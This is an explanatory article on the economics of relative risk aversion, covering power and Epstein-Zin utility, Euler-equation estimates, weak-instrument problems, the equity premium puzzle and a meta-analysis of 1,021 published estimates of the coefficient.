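# Relative risk aversion: what meta-analyses find about its plausible values

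## What relative risk aversion measures

Relative risk aversion measures how strongly a person dislikes risks that are proportional to what they consume or own. Economists usually write it as γ (gamma). Someone with a γ of zero cares only about the average outcome of a gamble. The higher a person's γ, the more of that average they will give up to avoid the uncertainty. Economists need a value for γ to model saving, share prices, insurance or taxation, but they disagree on it. Published estimates run from below zero to several hundred.

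### Utility and certainty equivalents

The definition of relative risk aversion starts from a utility function, u(c), which assigns a number to each level of consumption c. Consumption is everything a person uses up in a year, from food and rent to holidays. Utility rises with consumption, but normally by smaller and smaller amounts. The slope of the function, u'(c), is marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. Economists call its decline diminishing marginal utility.

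Bernoulli (1954), *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, is the English translation of a Latin paper that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli published in 1738. In it, he imagined a very poor man who gets a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats, for an average payout of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the poor man would be wise to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price, because a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man.

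Expected utility theory, which grew out of this idea, assumes that people rank gambles by the average utility of the outcomes instead of the average outcome. If a person's utility curve flattens, losing a given sum lowers their utility more than winning the same sum raises it, so they refuse a fair bet. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the person values as much as the gamble. The average outcome minus the certainty equivalent measures, in dollars, how much the person dislikes the risk.

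To compare people, economists need a measure of how sharply the curve bends. The second derivative u''(c) will not do by itself, because multiplying the whole utility function by ten changes u'' and changes no choice anyone makes. Dividing by u'(c) removes that problem, and multiplying by c turns the result into a measure for proportional risks:

γ = −c · u''(c) / u'(c)

Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed this measure in the mid-1960s, Pratt in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013). The coefficient γ is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by one percent. To remove a small risk, a person will give up roughly ½γσ² of average consumption, where σ is the standard deviation of consumption as a share of that average. With γ at 4 and σ at 10 percent, that comes to 2 percent of consumption.

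In principle γ could differ between a poor year and a rich one. Most applied work assumes that it does not, and uses power utility, the function with the same γ at every level of consumption:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

The utility function c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) has marginal utility c^(−γ), so its relative risk aversion is γ for every c. At γ = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so ln c replaces it. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) from the fraction doesn't affect any choice, and the result approaches ln c as γ approaches 1. Bernoulli proposed log utility, supposing that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which implies a logarithm.

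Under log utility, the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the geometric mean of its two outcomes. In Bernoulli's example, a player with 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair toss. The player will end with 50 or 150, and √(50 × 150) is just under 87, so playing is as bad as losing more than 13 ducats outright. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, staking the same 50 is as bad as losing a little over 6.

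### One gamble at different values of γ

A value of γ means little until it is attached to a choice. Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, offered a useful one. Suppose a person faces an even chance of consuming 50,000 dollars a year or 100,000 dollars a year. What sure level of consumption, X, would be exactly as good? Under power utility the answer is

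X = [½ · 50,000^(1−γ) + ½ · 100,000^(1−γ)]^(1/(1−γ))

For example, at γ = 2, utility is −1/c. The average of 1/50,000 and 1/100,000 is 0.000015, and one divided by that is about 66,700. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other values of γ, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| γ | Certainty equivalent (dollars a year) | Shortfall from the 75,000 average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 | 0 |
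| 1 | 70,700 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 66,700 | 8,300 |
| 3 | 63,200 | 11,800 |
| 5 | 58,600 | 16,400 |
| 10 | 54,000 | 21,000 |

Readers can judge these values by considering what people they know would choose. Somebody with a γ of 1 would take a guaranteed 71,000 over the gamble but would turn down 70,000. Somebody with a γ of 10 would take a guaranteed 55,000, only 5,000 more than the worst outcome, over an even chance of 100,000. The certainty equivalent can never fall below 50,000, so it changes little as γ rises beyond 10. Mankiw and Zeldes put it at 51,858 for γ = 20 and 51,209 for γ = 30. They thought answers as low as 51,858 implausible. This mattered because, in the standard model, only a γ of that order could explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds (the equity premium puzzle).

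This kind of introspection is good for ruling out very high values of γ but poor at distinguishing between values in the middle of the range. An answer of 66,700 implies a γ of 2 and an answer of 60,600 implies a γ of 4, but few people could say with confidence which is nearer their own.

The exercise works only if the gamble is large. By the ½γσ² rule, a person who consumes 75,000 dollars a year and has a γ of 10 would pay only about 67 cents to avoid a coin toss to win or lose 100 dollars. Plenty of people would pay more. Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* argues that a flattening utility curve does not plausibly explain why people refuse bets of 10, 100 or even 1,000 dollars. They refuse for some other reason, such as a special dislike of losses. An economist who infers γ from small bets will get enormous values that are a poor guide to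 how the same person would treat a risk to their whole standard of living.

The size of γ also depends on what c includes. γ has no units, so counting in dollars or euros makes no difference, but Meyer and Meyer showed in a 2005 article that leaving components out of c can change γ by an order of magnitude. Suppose a person consumes 100,000 dollars a year, half from a secure pension and half from investments, and has a γ of 2 over the total. An economist who counts only the investment half will measure a γ of 1 from the same choices.

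### Risk, time and the value of money

Power utility is popular partly because one parameter, γ, determines how people treat risk, how willing they are to shift consumption over time, and how fast the value of extra money falls as income rises.

Under power utility, relative risk aversion (γ) also determines how readily a household shifts consumption over time. A household that can save will move consumption from one year to another until an extra dollar is worth the same in both, after allowing for interest and impatience. Because marginal utility is c^(−γ), planned consumption growth rises by about 1/γ percentage points for each extra percentage point on the interest rate. This responsiveness is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, so ψ equals 1/γ. When the interest rate rises by one point, a household with a γ of 2 raises its planned growth by about half a point, and one with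 a γ of 10 by only about a tenth.

The same expression also gives the elasticity of marginal utility, which is the percentage fall in the value of an extra dollar when income rises by one percent. Under power utility, this elasticity equals γ. Doubling a family's income then divides the value of an extra dollar by 2 if γ is 1, by 4 if γ is 2, by 8 if γ is 3, and by 1,024 if γ is 10. If γ is 10 and we add up utility across families, one dollar for a family with an income of $50,000 does about as much good as a thousand dollars for a family with an income of $100,000.

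The overlap arises mathematically because the model adds up the same curve over the possible results of a gamble, the years of a life, or the members of a society. A curve that bends sharply penalises unevenness in all three. But whether a person dislikes gambling, whether they mind living leanly now to live well later, and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one are different questions. A cautious person need not dislike saving or favour redistribution, so evidence on one question may not settle the others.

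Surveys suggest that people treat risk, the value of money and time differently. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, put hypothetical choices to 278 Americans in 2005 and interviewed 207 of them again six months later, which let the researchers separate real differences between people from careless answers. For risk, they asked people to choose between a job with a secure income and a job that might raise or cut their lifetime income. For the value of money, they asked whether 1,000 dollars would make a bigger difference to a family like the respondent's than 4,000 dollars would to a family with twice the income. Someone with a γ of 2 would say the difference is the same. For time, they asked about paying 200 dollars now or a larger sum in a year, with income steady in one version and about to double in the other.

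The median γ was 0.59 for time, between 2.3 and 2.7 for the value of money to richer and poorer families, and 4.7 for jobs that might double a person's income. For jobs with smaller risks, where a person could gain at most 20 percent, it was 12.9. So a single γ did not fit even for risk alone, at stakes that would matter a good deal to any household. People who scored high on one measure also did not reliably score high on another. The correlation between attitudes to risk and to inequality was around 0.3, and attitudes to time were almost unrelated to either.

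The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, so the exact medians are not very reliable. The weak correlations are better supported, because Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues found similar ones in *Siblings, not triplets* (2009), using a survey of more than 3,000 people conducted for work on climate policy.

Epstein-Zin preferences, a utility function in which γ and ψ are separate parameters, are a partial remedy. The link between risk and the value of money has had less attention. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that this link is looser than textbooks suggest, even within expected utility theory. They split the utility function into two layers: what money is worth to a person when nothing is uncertain, and the person's attitude to risk, measured by a parameter α. If the first layer is logarithmic, the two combine into power utility with γ = 1 + α. A person whose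 choices between gambles show a γ of 3 may therefore value money as Bernoulli supposed and also dislike uncertainty. An economist who sees only those choices cannot tell this person from one for whom the value of an extra dollar falls with the cube of income.

### Estimates, calibrations and meta-analysis

A value of γ may be an estimate or a calibration. Researchers infer estimates from data, such as share returns, insurance purchases or survey answers, and assume calibrations to run models. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022) found in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* that the most common estimate is 1 and the most common calibration is 10, although one would expect calibrations to follow estimates. The *Journal of Economic Surveys* published the study in 2025 as *Relative Risk Aversion*.

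Estimates come from limited, noisy samples, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. As a rule of thumb, if the method is sound, a band of two standard errors either side of the estimate will contain the true value about 95 times in 100. An estimate of 4 is therefore evidence against true values of both 1 and 10 if its standard error is 1, but is compatible with either if its standard error is 3.5. Precision is the reciprocal of the standard error, so the first estimate is three and a half times as precise as the second.

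A meta-analysis treats published estimates as data. Meta-analysts collect every comparable estimate they can find, record its standard error and method, and usually give more weight to precise estimates. They can then calculate an average, examine which study features go with high or low estimates, and look for signs that researchers left some results unpublished.

This leaves three values of γ in contention. A value near 1 is the most common estimate, and it is also the average Elminejad and colleagues found for economics journals after correcting for selective publication. A value near 3 comes from research on saving. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek put ψ at about one third, and under power utility γ is the reciprocal of ψ, which is 3. (If ψ is that low, even a γ of exactly 1 would not justify log utility, which requires both to equal 1.) The value of 10 comes largely from a 1985 article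 in which Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott called it a reasonable upper bound, and many modellers cite them to justify using it. In the gamble, a typical person facing an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000 dollars a year would settle for about 70,700 dollars if γ is 1, about 63,200 if it is 3 and about 54,000 if it is 10.

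## Estimating risk aversion from consumption and asset returns

Households choose how much risk to bear when they divide their wealth between shares and safe bonds, and how much consumption to postpone when they save. The consumption Euler equation links both choices to γ. According to Elminejad and colleagues, it is by far the most common framework for estimating γ in economics and finance.

### The consumption Euler equation

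Suppose a household gives up one dollar of consumption this year, invests it, and spends the proceeds next year. It loses the marginal utility of a dollar now. It gains whatever the investment pays, multiplied by next year's marginal utility and discounted a little because people are impatient. If the expected gain were larger than the loss, the household should have saved more, and if it were smaller, it should have saved less. For a household that has already found its best plan, the two are equal:

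u'(cₜ) = β · Eₜ[(1 + Rₜ₊₁) · u'(cₜ₊₁)]

Here cₜ is consumption this year, Rₜ₊₁ is the return on the investment after inflation, and β is a discount factor slightly below one. Eₜ means the average over everything that might happen, given what the household knows this year. Under power utility u'(c) is c^(−γ), so dividing both sides by this year's marginal utility gives

1 = Eₜ[β · (cₜ₊₁/cₜ)^(−γ) · (1 + Rₜ₊₁)]

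The middle term is the value of an extra dollar next year relative to one today. Ignoring impatience, if γ is 2, a dollar received after consumption has grown by 10 percent is worth about 83 cents, and one received after consumption has fallen by 10 percent is worth $1.23. If γ is 10, the values are 39 cents and $2.87. So a cautious household puts a low value on investments that pay mostly in good years and will hold them only if their average return is high.

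The equation should hold for every asset that the household can freely buy and sell, which is what lets economists work backwards to γ. Take an invented economy in which good and bad years are equally likely. In a good year consumption grows by 5.4 percent and shares earn 22 points more than safe bills. In a bad year consumption falls by 1.8 percent and shares earn 10 points less than bills. A household is content with its mix of shares and bills if the gain in good years, weighted by the value of a dollar then, matches the weighted loss in bad years:

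22 × 1.054^(−γ) = 10 × 0.982^(−γ)

With γ at 2, the left side is 19.8 and the right side is 10.4, so the household should buy more shares. With γ at 20, the two sides are 7.7 and 14.4, so it should sell some. The two sides match when γ is just over 11, which is the estimate if people in this economy are content with what they hold.

### From real data to an estimate

Real data have many periods and several assets, and nobody observes what households expected. In the early 1980s Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton addressed this with the generalized method of moments. For trial values of γ and β, an economist calculates how far the expression inside the brackets was from one in each quarter. These errors will not be zero, since households cannot foresee the future, but they should average zero. They should also be unrelated to anything households already knew, such as last year's inflation,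 because otherwise people could have used that knowledge to plan better. The economist therefore multiplies the errors by several of these known variables, called instruments, and averages each product. A computer searches for the γ and β that bring all the averages closest to zero, giving more weight to the averages that are estimated most precisely.

The other common method is a regression. If consumption growth and returns follow a bell curve in logarithms, the Euler equation under power utility becomes a straight line:

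expected return = constant + γ × expected consumption growth

One can also turn the line around, so that expected consumption growth equals a constant plus 1/γ times the expected return.

An ordinary regression using actual consumption growth and actual returns would give the wrong slope, because surprises move both. Good economic news can lift share prices and spending in the same quarter, although households hadn't planned to spend more. Economists therefore first predict returns (or consumption growth) from the instruments, then use only the predicted part in the regression. Yogo (2004), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution When Instruments Are Weak*, did this for eleven rich countries, using the interest rate, inflation, consumption growth and the ratio of dividends to share prices as instruments.

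Yogo lagged each of these instruments by two periods. Official consumption figures are totals for a whole quarter or year, so news that arrives in the middle of one period shows up partly in the growth rate of the next. An instrument lagged by only one period may therefore be correlated with that news. Hall (1985), in *Real Interest and Consumption*, concluded that a timing error of this kind explained earlier findings that consumption responds strongly to interest rates.

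### One coefficient with two meanings

We can interpret the slope in this regression as γ, if the household is choosing between risks, or as 1/ψ, if it is choosing between years. Under power utility the two are equal, so the choice of interpretation doesn't matter. If they differ, as the surveys by Kimball and colleagues suggest, an economist has to decide which one the slope measures.

Hansen and Singleton called it relative risk aversion. Hall thought this was a mistake. His paper, which became a much-cited article in 1988, borrowed a more flexible kind of preferences from the economist Larry Selden. A household with these preferences first converts next year's uncertain consumption into its certainty equivalent, using one curve that depends only on γ. It then weighs that sure amount against this year's consumption, using a second curve that depends only on ψ. Hall worked out the best plan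 for such a household and found that

expected consumption growth = constant + ψ × expected return

Risk aversion affects only the constant, where it is combined with the variances of consumption and returns. The slope is ψ regardless of the household's risk aversion, so γ can't be estimated by comparing consumption growth with a single interest rate. Hall argued that estimating γ requires at least two assets, to see how much extra return people require on the riskier one.

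Hall's slopes were tiny because expected returns had varied considerably since the war while consumption growth had barely changed. He concluded that ψ was unlikely to be much above 0.1 and might be zero. Under power utility, a ψ of 0.1 implies a γ of 10. On Hall's reading, it implies only that people shift little spending from year to year when interest rates change.

Kocherlakota (1990), in *Disentangling the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion from the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution*, reached the opposite conclusion for the case where consumption growth is independent and identically distributed, so that past growth does not help predict future growth. In that case, an economist who wrongly assumes power utility still recovers the household's true γ, whatever the value of ψ. Kocherlakota found that this case describes annual US data fairly accurately.

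Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different kinds of evidence. Hall's slope comes from changes over time in expected returns and expected consumption growth. If expected growth never changes, as Kocherlakota assumes, there is no slope to measure. All the information about preferences is then in average returns, especially the average gap between returns on shares and bonds, which depends on γ. An estimate from a single interest rate is therefore better evidence about ψ, and an estimate from the gap between assets is better evidence about γ. Papers have reported both as "risk aversion", which is a problem for anyone collecting published values.

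### Epstein-Zin preferences

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, and separately Philippe Weil, proposed preferences that keep the two parameters apart and still give an Euler equation that economists can estimate. The household's utility today, Uₜ, depends on current consumption and on the utility it expects from next year onwards:

Uₜ = [(1 − β) · cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + β · μₜ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

μₜ = (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

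The second line is the certainty equivalent from the previous section, applied to the whole uncertain future instead of one year's consumption. It depends on γ but not on ψ. The first line combines that certainty equivalent with current consumption, and ψ determines how much the household minds a difference between the two. When γ equals 1/ψ, the formula reduces to power utility.

Epstein-Zin preferences separate risk aversion (γ) from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (ψ), but they also make people care about when they learn their future consumption. Suppose ten coin tosses will fix a person's consumption in each of the next ten years, and nothing they do can change the results. They can see all the tosses today or one each year. Under power utility, people do not care which. With Epstein-Zin preferences, a household prefers to know early if its γ is greater than 1/ψ and late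 if its γ is smaller. A γ of 10 with a ψ of 1.5, a common choice in finance, implies a strong preference for early news. Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki calculated in 2014 that, in a standard model of consumption risk, people with such preferences would give up about a quarter of their lifetime consumption just to learn their future sooner, which few economists find believable.

The separation is incomplete, because choosing γ and ψ also fixes an attitude to the timing of news. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, point out that Epstein and Zin gave this warning themselves. The alternative that Selden helped develop, a descendant of the preferences Hall used, fully separates attitudes to time and risk and makes people indifferent to when they hear the news. But it also makes them inconsistent over time, so in some situations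 a household will abandon tomorrow the plan it thinks best today.

Economists have other ways to break the link between γ and ψ:

- With habits, utility depends on how far consumption exceeds what the household is used to, so someone living close to their habit is very averse to risk even if the utility curve bends only gently.
- With a reference level, people judge consumption against an outside benchmark. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* takes this approach, partly on the ground that the Epstein-Zin measure of risk aversion has no clear meaning independent of ψ.
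- Under ambiguity aversion, people dislike not knowing the odds, over and above their dislike of known risks.
- Under disappointment aversion, people give extra weight to outcomes below the certainty equivalent.

### The equity premium puzzle

The gap between the average return on shares and on safe assets is the equity premium. Under power utility, the Euler equation for shares minus the one for bills gives a simple approximation:

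equity premium ≈ γ × covariance of share returns with consumption growth

The covariance of share returns with consumption growth is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation. It measures how strongly falls in the market tend to coincide with cuts in consumption.

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, used US data for 1889 to 1978. Shares earned an average of 6.98 percent a year after inflation and short-term safe debt earned 0.80 percent, so the premium was 6.18 points. The standard deviation was 16.5 percent for share returns and 3.6 percent for consumption growth. If the two had been perfectly correlated, their covariance would have been 0.165 × 0.036, or about 0.0059, and relative risk aversion (γ) would have to be 0.0618 / 0.0059, or about 10.5. The actual correlation is much lower. At 0.4, which is about right for annual US data, the required γ is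 26, and at 0.2 it is 52.

Judging by the gamble over 50,000 or 100,000 dollars a year, few people are that cautious. The problem arises because national consumption is very smooth. Shares are risky, but their risk barely affects what the average person consumes, so only an extreme dislike of small changes in consumption could explain such a large reward for holding them.

Mehra and Prescott built a model economy whose consumption growth had the same average, variability and year-to-year correlation as the US data, and looked for the largest equity premium it could generate with γ capped at 10. The largest was 0.35 percentage points. This is even less than the formula suggests for a γ of 10, because they also required the model's safe interest rate to stay below 4 percent. Consumption grew by 1.8 percent a year on average, and under power utility a household with a high γ would want to borrow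 to raise its consumption now, when it is poorer, unless the interest rate was high. With a γ of 10, the safe rate would have to be around 12 percent. Keeping it below 4 percent limits γ to about 2.5.

Mehra and Prescott based their cap of 10 on a short review of earlier research. Kenneth Arrow had argued on theoretical grounds for a value near 1, a study of household portfolios had found about 2, and studies of farmers, business cycles and trade had given values between about zero and 2. Mehra and Prescott conceded that each of these could be challenged, but thought that together they justified a maximum of 10. They needed a maximum because, with a large enough γ, small adjustments to the assumed consumption process can produce almost any pair of returns. The cap was generous, at about five times the highest value they cited, and the evidence does not support using 10 as a typical value.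 They thought the most likely solution was a model without the complete and frictionless markets they had assumed, and did not conclude that people were very risk-averse.

Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, showed that separating γ from ψ, as Epstein-Zin preferences do, does not solve the equity premium puzzle. These preferences allow a γ high enough to explain the premium and a ψ high enough to keep interest rates low, but the γ required is still implausible. Low estimates of ψ also raise a second puzzle, because they suggest that people dislike uneven consumption too much for the safe rate to be as low as it is.

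### Long-run risk

Long-run risk models, which Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron introduced in 2004, produce a realistic premium with a γ of about 10. They assume that expected consumption growth drifts up and down slowly, so that a small piece of bad news today means lower growth for years. Under Epstein-Zin preferences, the equity premium is approximately

(θ/ψ) × cov(shares, consumption growth) + (1 − θ) × cov(shares, total wealth), with θ = (1 − γ)/(1 − 1/ψ)

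where total wealth means the return on everything the household owns, including its future earnings. With γ at 10 and ψ at 1.5, θ is −27, and the premium is −18 times the first covariance plus 28 times the second. If growth is unpredictable, wealth and consumption rise and fall together, the two covariances are equal, and the premium is 10 times either of them. ψ has dropped out, which is Kocherlakota's result again. But if shares and wealth both react to news about future growth, the second covariance is larger than the first. If it is half as large again, the premium is 24 times the covariance with consumption. An economist who assumed power utility would conclude that γ was 24, when it is really 10.

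The argument depends on a slow drift in expected growth and a ψ above one, both of which are hard to verify. The drift is so small that a century of data can barely distinguish it from no drift. Good news about growth promises more income, which raises the value of wealth, but it also makes people want to spend more now, which pushes up interest rates and lowers that value. The first effect is stronger only if ψ is greater than one, and Hall's estimates were far below that. Bansal and Yaron replied that changes in volatility bias such regressions downwards. Yogo showed that the slope is still a sound measure of ψ if the instruments are unrelated to those changes, so the disagreement is about whether that condition holds.

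### Weak instruments

The regressions also have a problem with weak instruments, which barely predict the variable they are meant to predict. The predicted part of that variable is then mostly noise, so the estimates can be badly biased, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Consumption growth and share returns are both very hard to predict, while interest rates are easier.

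Yogo used weak instruments to explain a contradiction. With quarterly US data for 1947 to 1998, regressing consumption growth on the interest rate gives a 95 percent interval for ψ of −0.14 to 0.28. Under power utility, a positive ψ in that range means a γ of at least 3.6. Regressing the interest rate on consumption growth gives an interval for 1/ψ, and so for γ, of −0.73 to 2.14. No value of γ fits both intervals, although they come from the same data and equation. The first regression needs instruments that predict interest rates, which work tolerably well, while the second needs instruments that predict consumption growth, which hardly work at all.

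*Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (2025) re-estimates both regressions on Yogo's data with two standard methods, two-stage least squares and limited information maximum likelihood. The two methods should give nearly the same estimates when the instruments are strong.

| Country | ψ, least squares | ψ, maximum likelihood | 1/ψ, least squares | 1/ψ, maximum likelihood |
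|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 34.11 |
| United Kingdom | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 6.21 |
| Australia | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 30.03 |
| Sweden | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.10 | −399.86 |

The estimates agree about ψ but differ widely about 1/ψ. An economist using textbook methods on the US data could estimate γ as either 0.68 or 34. The F-statistic, a common measure of instrument strength, was below 3 in all eleven countries when the instruments were used to predict consumption growth. The strictest threshold for trusting the results was around 18.

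Statisticians have since developed confidence intervals that remain valid when instruments are weak, by keeping every value that a test does not reject. If the instruments contain no information, the interval becomes infinitely wide. Yogo's robust intervals for ψ, based on quarterly interest rates, stayed below 0.5 in all eleven countries. Under power utility this would put γ at 2 or more, with no upper limit, but Yogo hesitated to draw conclusions about risk aversion from estimates of ψ. With share returns in place of interest rates, most of the intervals were too wide to be useful. When he required one ψ to fit both US interest rates and US share returns, the test rejected every value. That may be because many households own no shares, so the equation for shares doesn't describe them.

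Ascari, Magnusson and Mavroeidis (2021), in *Empirical evidence on the Euler equation for consumption in the US*, applied newer robust methods to postwar data and varied the instruments, the consumption series and the form of the equation. Their estimates changed little with these choices but a great deal with the choice of asset. With safe returns, ψ was tightly estimated around zero, and with share returns it was positive but very imprecise. Even under power utility, where γ = 1/ψ, a tight estimate of ψ near zero does not give a tight estimate of γ, because γ is 20 when ψ is 0.05 and 100 when ψ is 0.01. Elminejad and colleagues describe the range for γ implied by this work as wide. Haque and Magnusson, in *Identification Robust Empirical Evidence on the Open Economy IS-Curve*, also found low values of ψ in several open economies, after allowing for habits and for households that spend all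 their income as it arrives.

In *Risk aversion vs. intertemporal substitution*, Neely, Roy and Whiteman attributed the disagreement between Hansen and Singleton's small γ and Hall's small ψ to weak instruments. They concluded that the data could not settle the matter without prior beliefs drawn from economic theory.

Estimating γ directly from the Epstein-Zin Euler equation avoids confusing it with ψ, but it requires the return on total wealth. Most of that wealth is people's future earnings, which have no market price, so economists use the stock market as a stand-in or infer the return from a model. The choice affects the estimate. Chen, Favilukis and Ludvigson (2011), in *An Estimation of Economic Models with Recursive Preferences*, estimated γ at 17 to 60, with lower values for shareholders' consumption than for aggregate consumption. *Accounting for Human Capital and Weak Identification*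 adds an estimated return on future earnings to quarterly US data for 1959 to 2001 and uses tests robust to weak instruments. Its 95 percent confidence sets include values of γ of around 2 or lower, with ψ close to one.

Claassen and Ronchetti (2023), in *Structural estimation of recursive preferences*, jointly estimated γ at 16.4 and ψ at 1.74. The 90 percent interval for ψ ran from 0.10 to 2.66, which covers both Hall's view and Bansal and Yaron's. The interval for γ ran from 1.85 to 40.3. A person with the lowest γ in that interval would accept as little as 67,200 dollars a year in place of an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000, while a person with the highest would accept as little as 50,900.

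## The 1,021 estimates and the values economists assume

Individual studies leave γ very uncertain, so conclusions about its value depend heavily on how one combines them. Elminejad and colleagues collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies that use the consumption Euler equation. They also collected 446 values that economists assumed in their models, to see whether the assumptions match the evidence.

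### Finding the studies

The researchers searched Google Scholar for this combination of terms:

"relative risk aversion" AND estimate AND ("recursive utility" OR Epstein-Zin)

Recursive utility is the family of preferences to which Epstein-Zin preferences belong. The search found 3,830 studies. The researchers read the abstracts of the first 1,500, in the order in which Google Scholar listed them, and dropped 786 that seemed to contain no estimate of risk aversion. They examined the other 714 in detail and kept the 92 that met three conditions:

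- The study estimates γ from the consumption Euler equation.
- It reports a standard error for the estimate, or enough information to calculate one.
- It separates γ from ψ.

Elminejad and colleagues ended their search on 16 May 2022 and included 15 unpublished papers. Two of the three researchers independently copied the numbers out of the studies, and the third settled any differences. For each estimate they also recorded 30 features of the study, such as the country and the estimation method, for more than 30,000 data points in all. Havránek, Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for meta-analysis in economics*, ask for this kind of double coding and a measure of how often the coders agreed. Elminejad and colleagues do not report that measure, but they posted their data and code online.

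The third condition removes most of the literature. Most Euler equation studies assume power utility, and the researchers left these out because the number they report could be read as either γ or 1/ψ. This excludes Hansen and Singleton's estimates and Yogo's regressions for eleven countries. For a quarter of the estimates in the sample, the original researchers separated the two parameters by assuming a value for ψ and estimating only γ.

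The search terms narrow the sample further, because the search finds papers that separate γ from ψ with habits or a reference level only if they also mention recursive utility or Epstein-Zin. About 90 percent of the estimates use Epstein-Zin preferences.

Requiring a standard error also makes the studies that deal most carefully with weak instruments the hardest to include. Tests that remain valid with weak instruments usually produce a range of values for γ and no standard error, and a study that reports only such a range cannot enter the sample.

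### The raw figures

The table gives the figures from the 2022 version of the study. The abstract of the 2025 journal article by Elminejad and colleagues gives the same numbers of estimates and studies.

| | Number of values | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 1,021 | 23.36 | 3.77 | 98.58 |
| Estimates, economics journals | 590 | 7.50 | 1.26 | 30.74 |
| Estimates, finance journals | 431 | 45.05 | 17.82 | 144.71 |
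| All calibrations | 446 | 14.33 | 6.00 | 30.10 |
| Calibrations, economics journals | 237 | 17.14 | 6.00 | 35.74 |
| Calibrations, finance journals | 209 | 11.12 | 6.00 | 21.66 |

The mean estimate is about six times the median because a minority of estimates are very large. If nine estimates of γ are 3 and a tenth is 200, the median is 3 and the mean is 22.7.

Estimates of γ are prone to this because they often come from dividing by a small number, such as the covariance in the equity premium formula. An error that pushes the covariance towards zero can add hundreds to the estimate, while an equal error in the other direction lowers it much less. The largest estimates also tend to be very noisy. The average standard error in the sample is 77, more than three times the average estimate, although a few huge standard errors account for much of that.

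To limit the influence of these extremes, Elminejad and colleagues winsorize the estimates at the 5 percent level. Winsorizing replaces every value beyond a cut-off near each end of the range with the cut-off itself. If the 5 percent applies to each end, as is usual, this changes about 51 estimates at each end and leaves the median the same. An estimate of 900 stays in the data as a high value, but it can no longer move the average by itself.

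The winsorizing cut-off is a matter of judgement. *Meta-Analysis of Social Science Research* (Irsova, Doucouliagos and colleagues, 2023), a guide that two of the risk aversion study's researchers helped write, recommends being careful with winsorizing and showing how the results change with the treatment of outliers. The risk aversion study reports results only for winsorizing at the 5 percent level.

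### Estimates against calibrations

The researchers looked for calibrations by running the same search with "calibration" in place of "estimate". They included only published papers and stopped when they had 200 usable ones, which together contained 446 assumed values.

By far the most common calibration is 10, Mehra and Prescott's upper bound. A high γ makes it easier to match the equity premium. Economists who use 10 often also try 2.5, 5 and 20 to check whether their results depend on the choice. All 446 calibrations are positive, while some of the estimates are negative.

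It is less clear why 1 is the most common estimate. Of the 1,021 estimates, 590 come from economics journals, and half of those are below 1.3. The form of the Epstein-Zin equations may add to the cluster. The Euler equation for total wealth raises an expression in consumption growth and the return on wealth to the power θ, the same θ as in the long-run risk formula, and requires the result to average one. If γ is 1, θ is zero, and the equation holds whatever the data, because any positive number to the power zero is one. This can pull a computer's search for the best fit towards γ = 1 even when the data do not support that value. Subtracting one from the expression raised to the power θ, then dividing by θ, avoids the problem. Elminejad and colleagues set out both versions of the equation, but the study features they recorded do not include which version each study used.

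In economics journals the median estimate is about a fifth of the median calibration, while in finance journals it is about three times that. In the gamble over 50,000 or 100,000 dollars a year, a person whose risk aversion equals the median estimate from economics journals would settle for a certain income of about 69,600 dollars. The figure is 57,100 dollars at the median calibration and 52,100 dollars at the median estimate from finance journals.

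The claim that economists assume more risk aversion than they find needs qualifying. The 2022 abstract says that calibrations are "typically" larger than estimates, and the 2025 abstract says "systematically". That is true of economics journals and of the overall medians, but the overall mean is higher for estimates than for calibrations. In finance, the claim could hold only after correcting for selective publication, which lowers the average estimate to between 2 and 7.

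Because of the search terms, all 200 papers that supply the calibrations also mention recursive utility or Epstein-Zin preferences, and work in that literature often aims to explain asset prices. The sample leaves out macroeconomists who assume log utility, or power utility with a γ of 2. The value of 10 is therefore popular in models that separate γ from ψ, but it is probably higher than what economists in general assume.

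The comparison shows that the calibrations have little connection with the evidence in their own field. The median estimates in the two fields differ by a factor of 14, yet modellers in both typically assume a value of 6. The estimates are so scattered that a modeller can find a published one to support almost any value up to at least 50.

### Stopping at 1,500

Elminejad and colleagues stopped after 1,500 of the 3,830 studies because reading more was not feasible. About 6 percent of these entered the sample. At the same rate, the remaining 2,330 would have added about 140 more, though the true number is probably much lower if Google Scholar lists the closest matches first.

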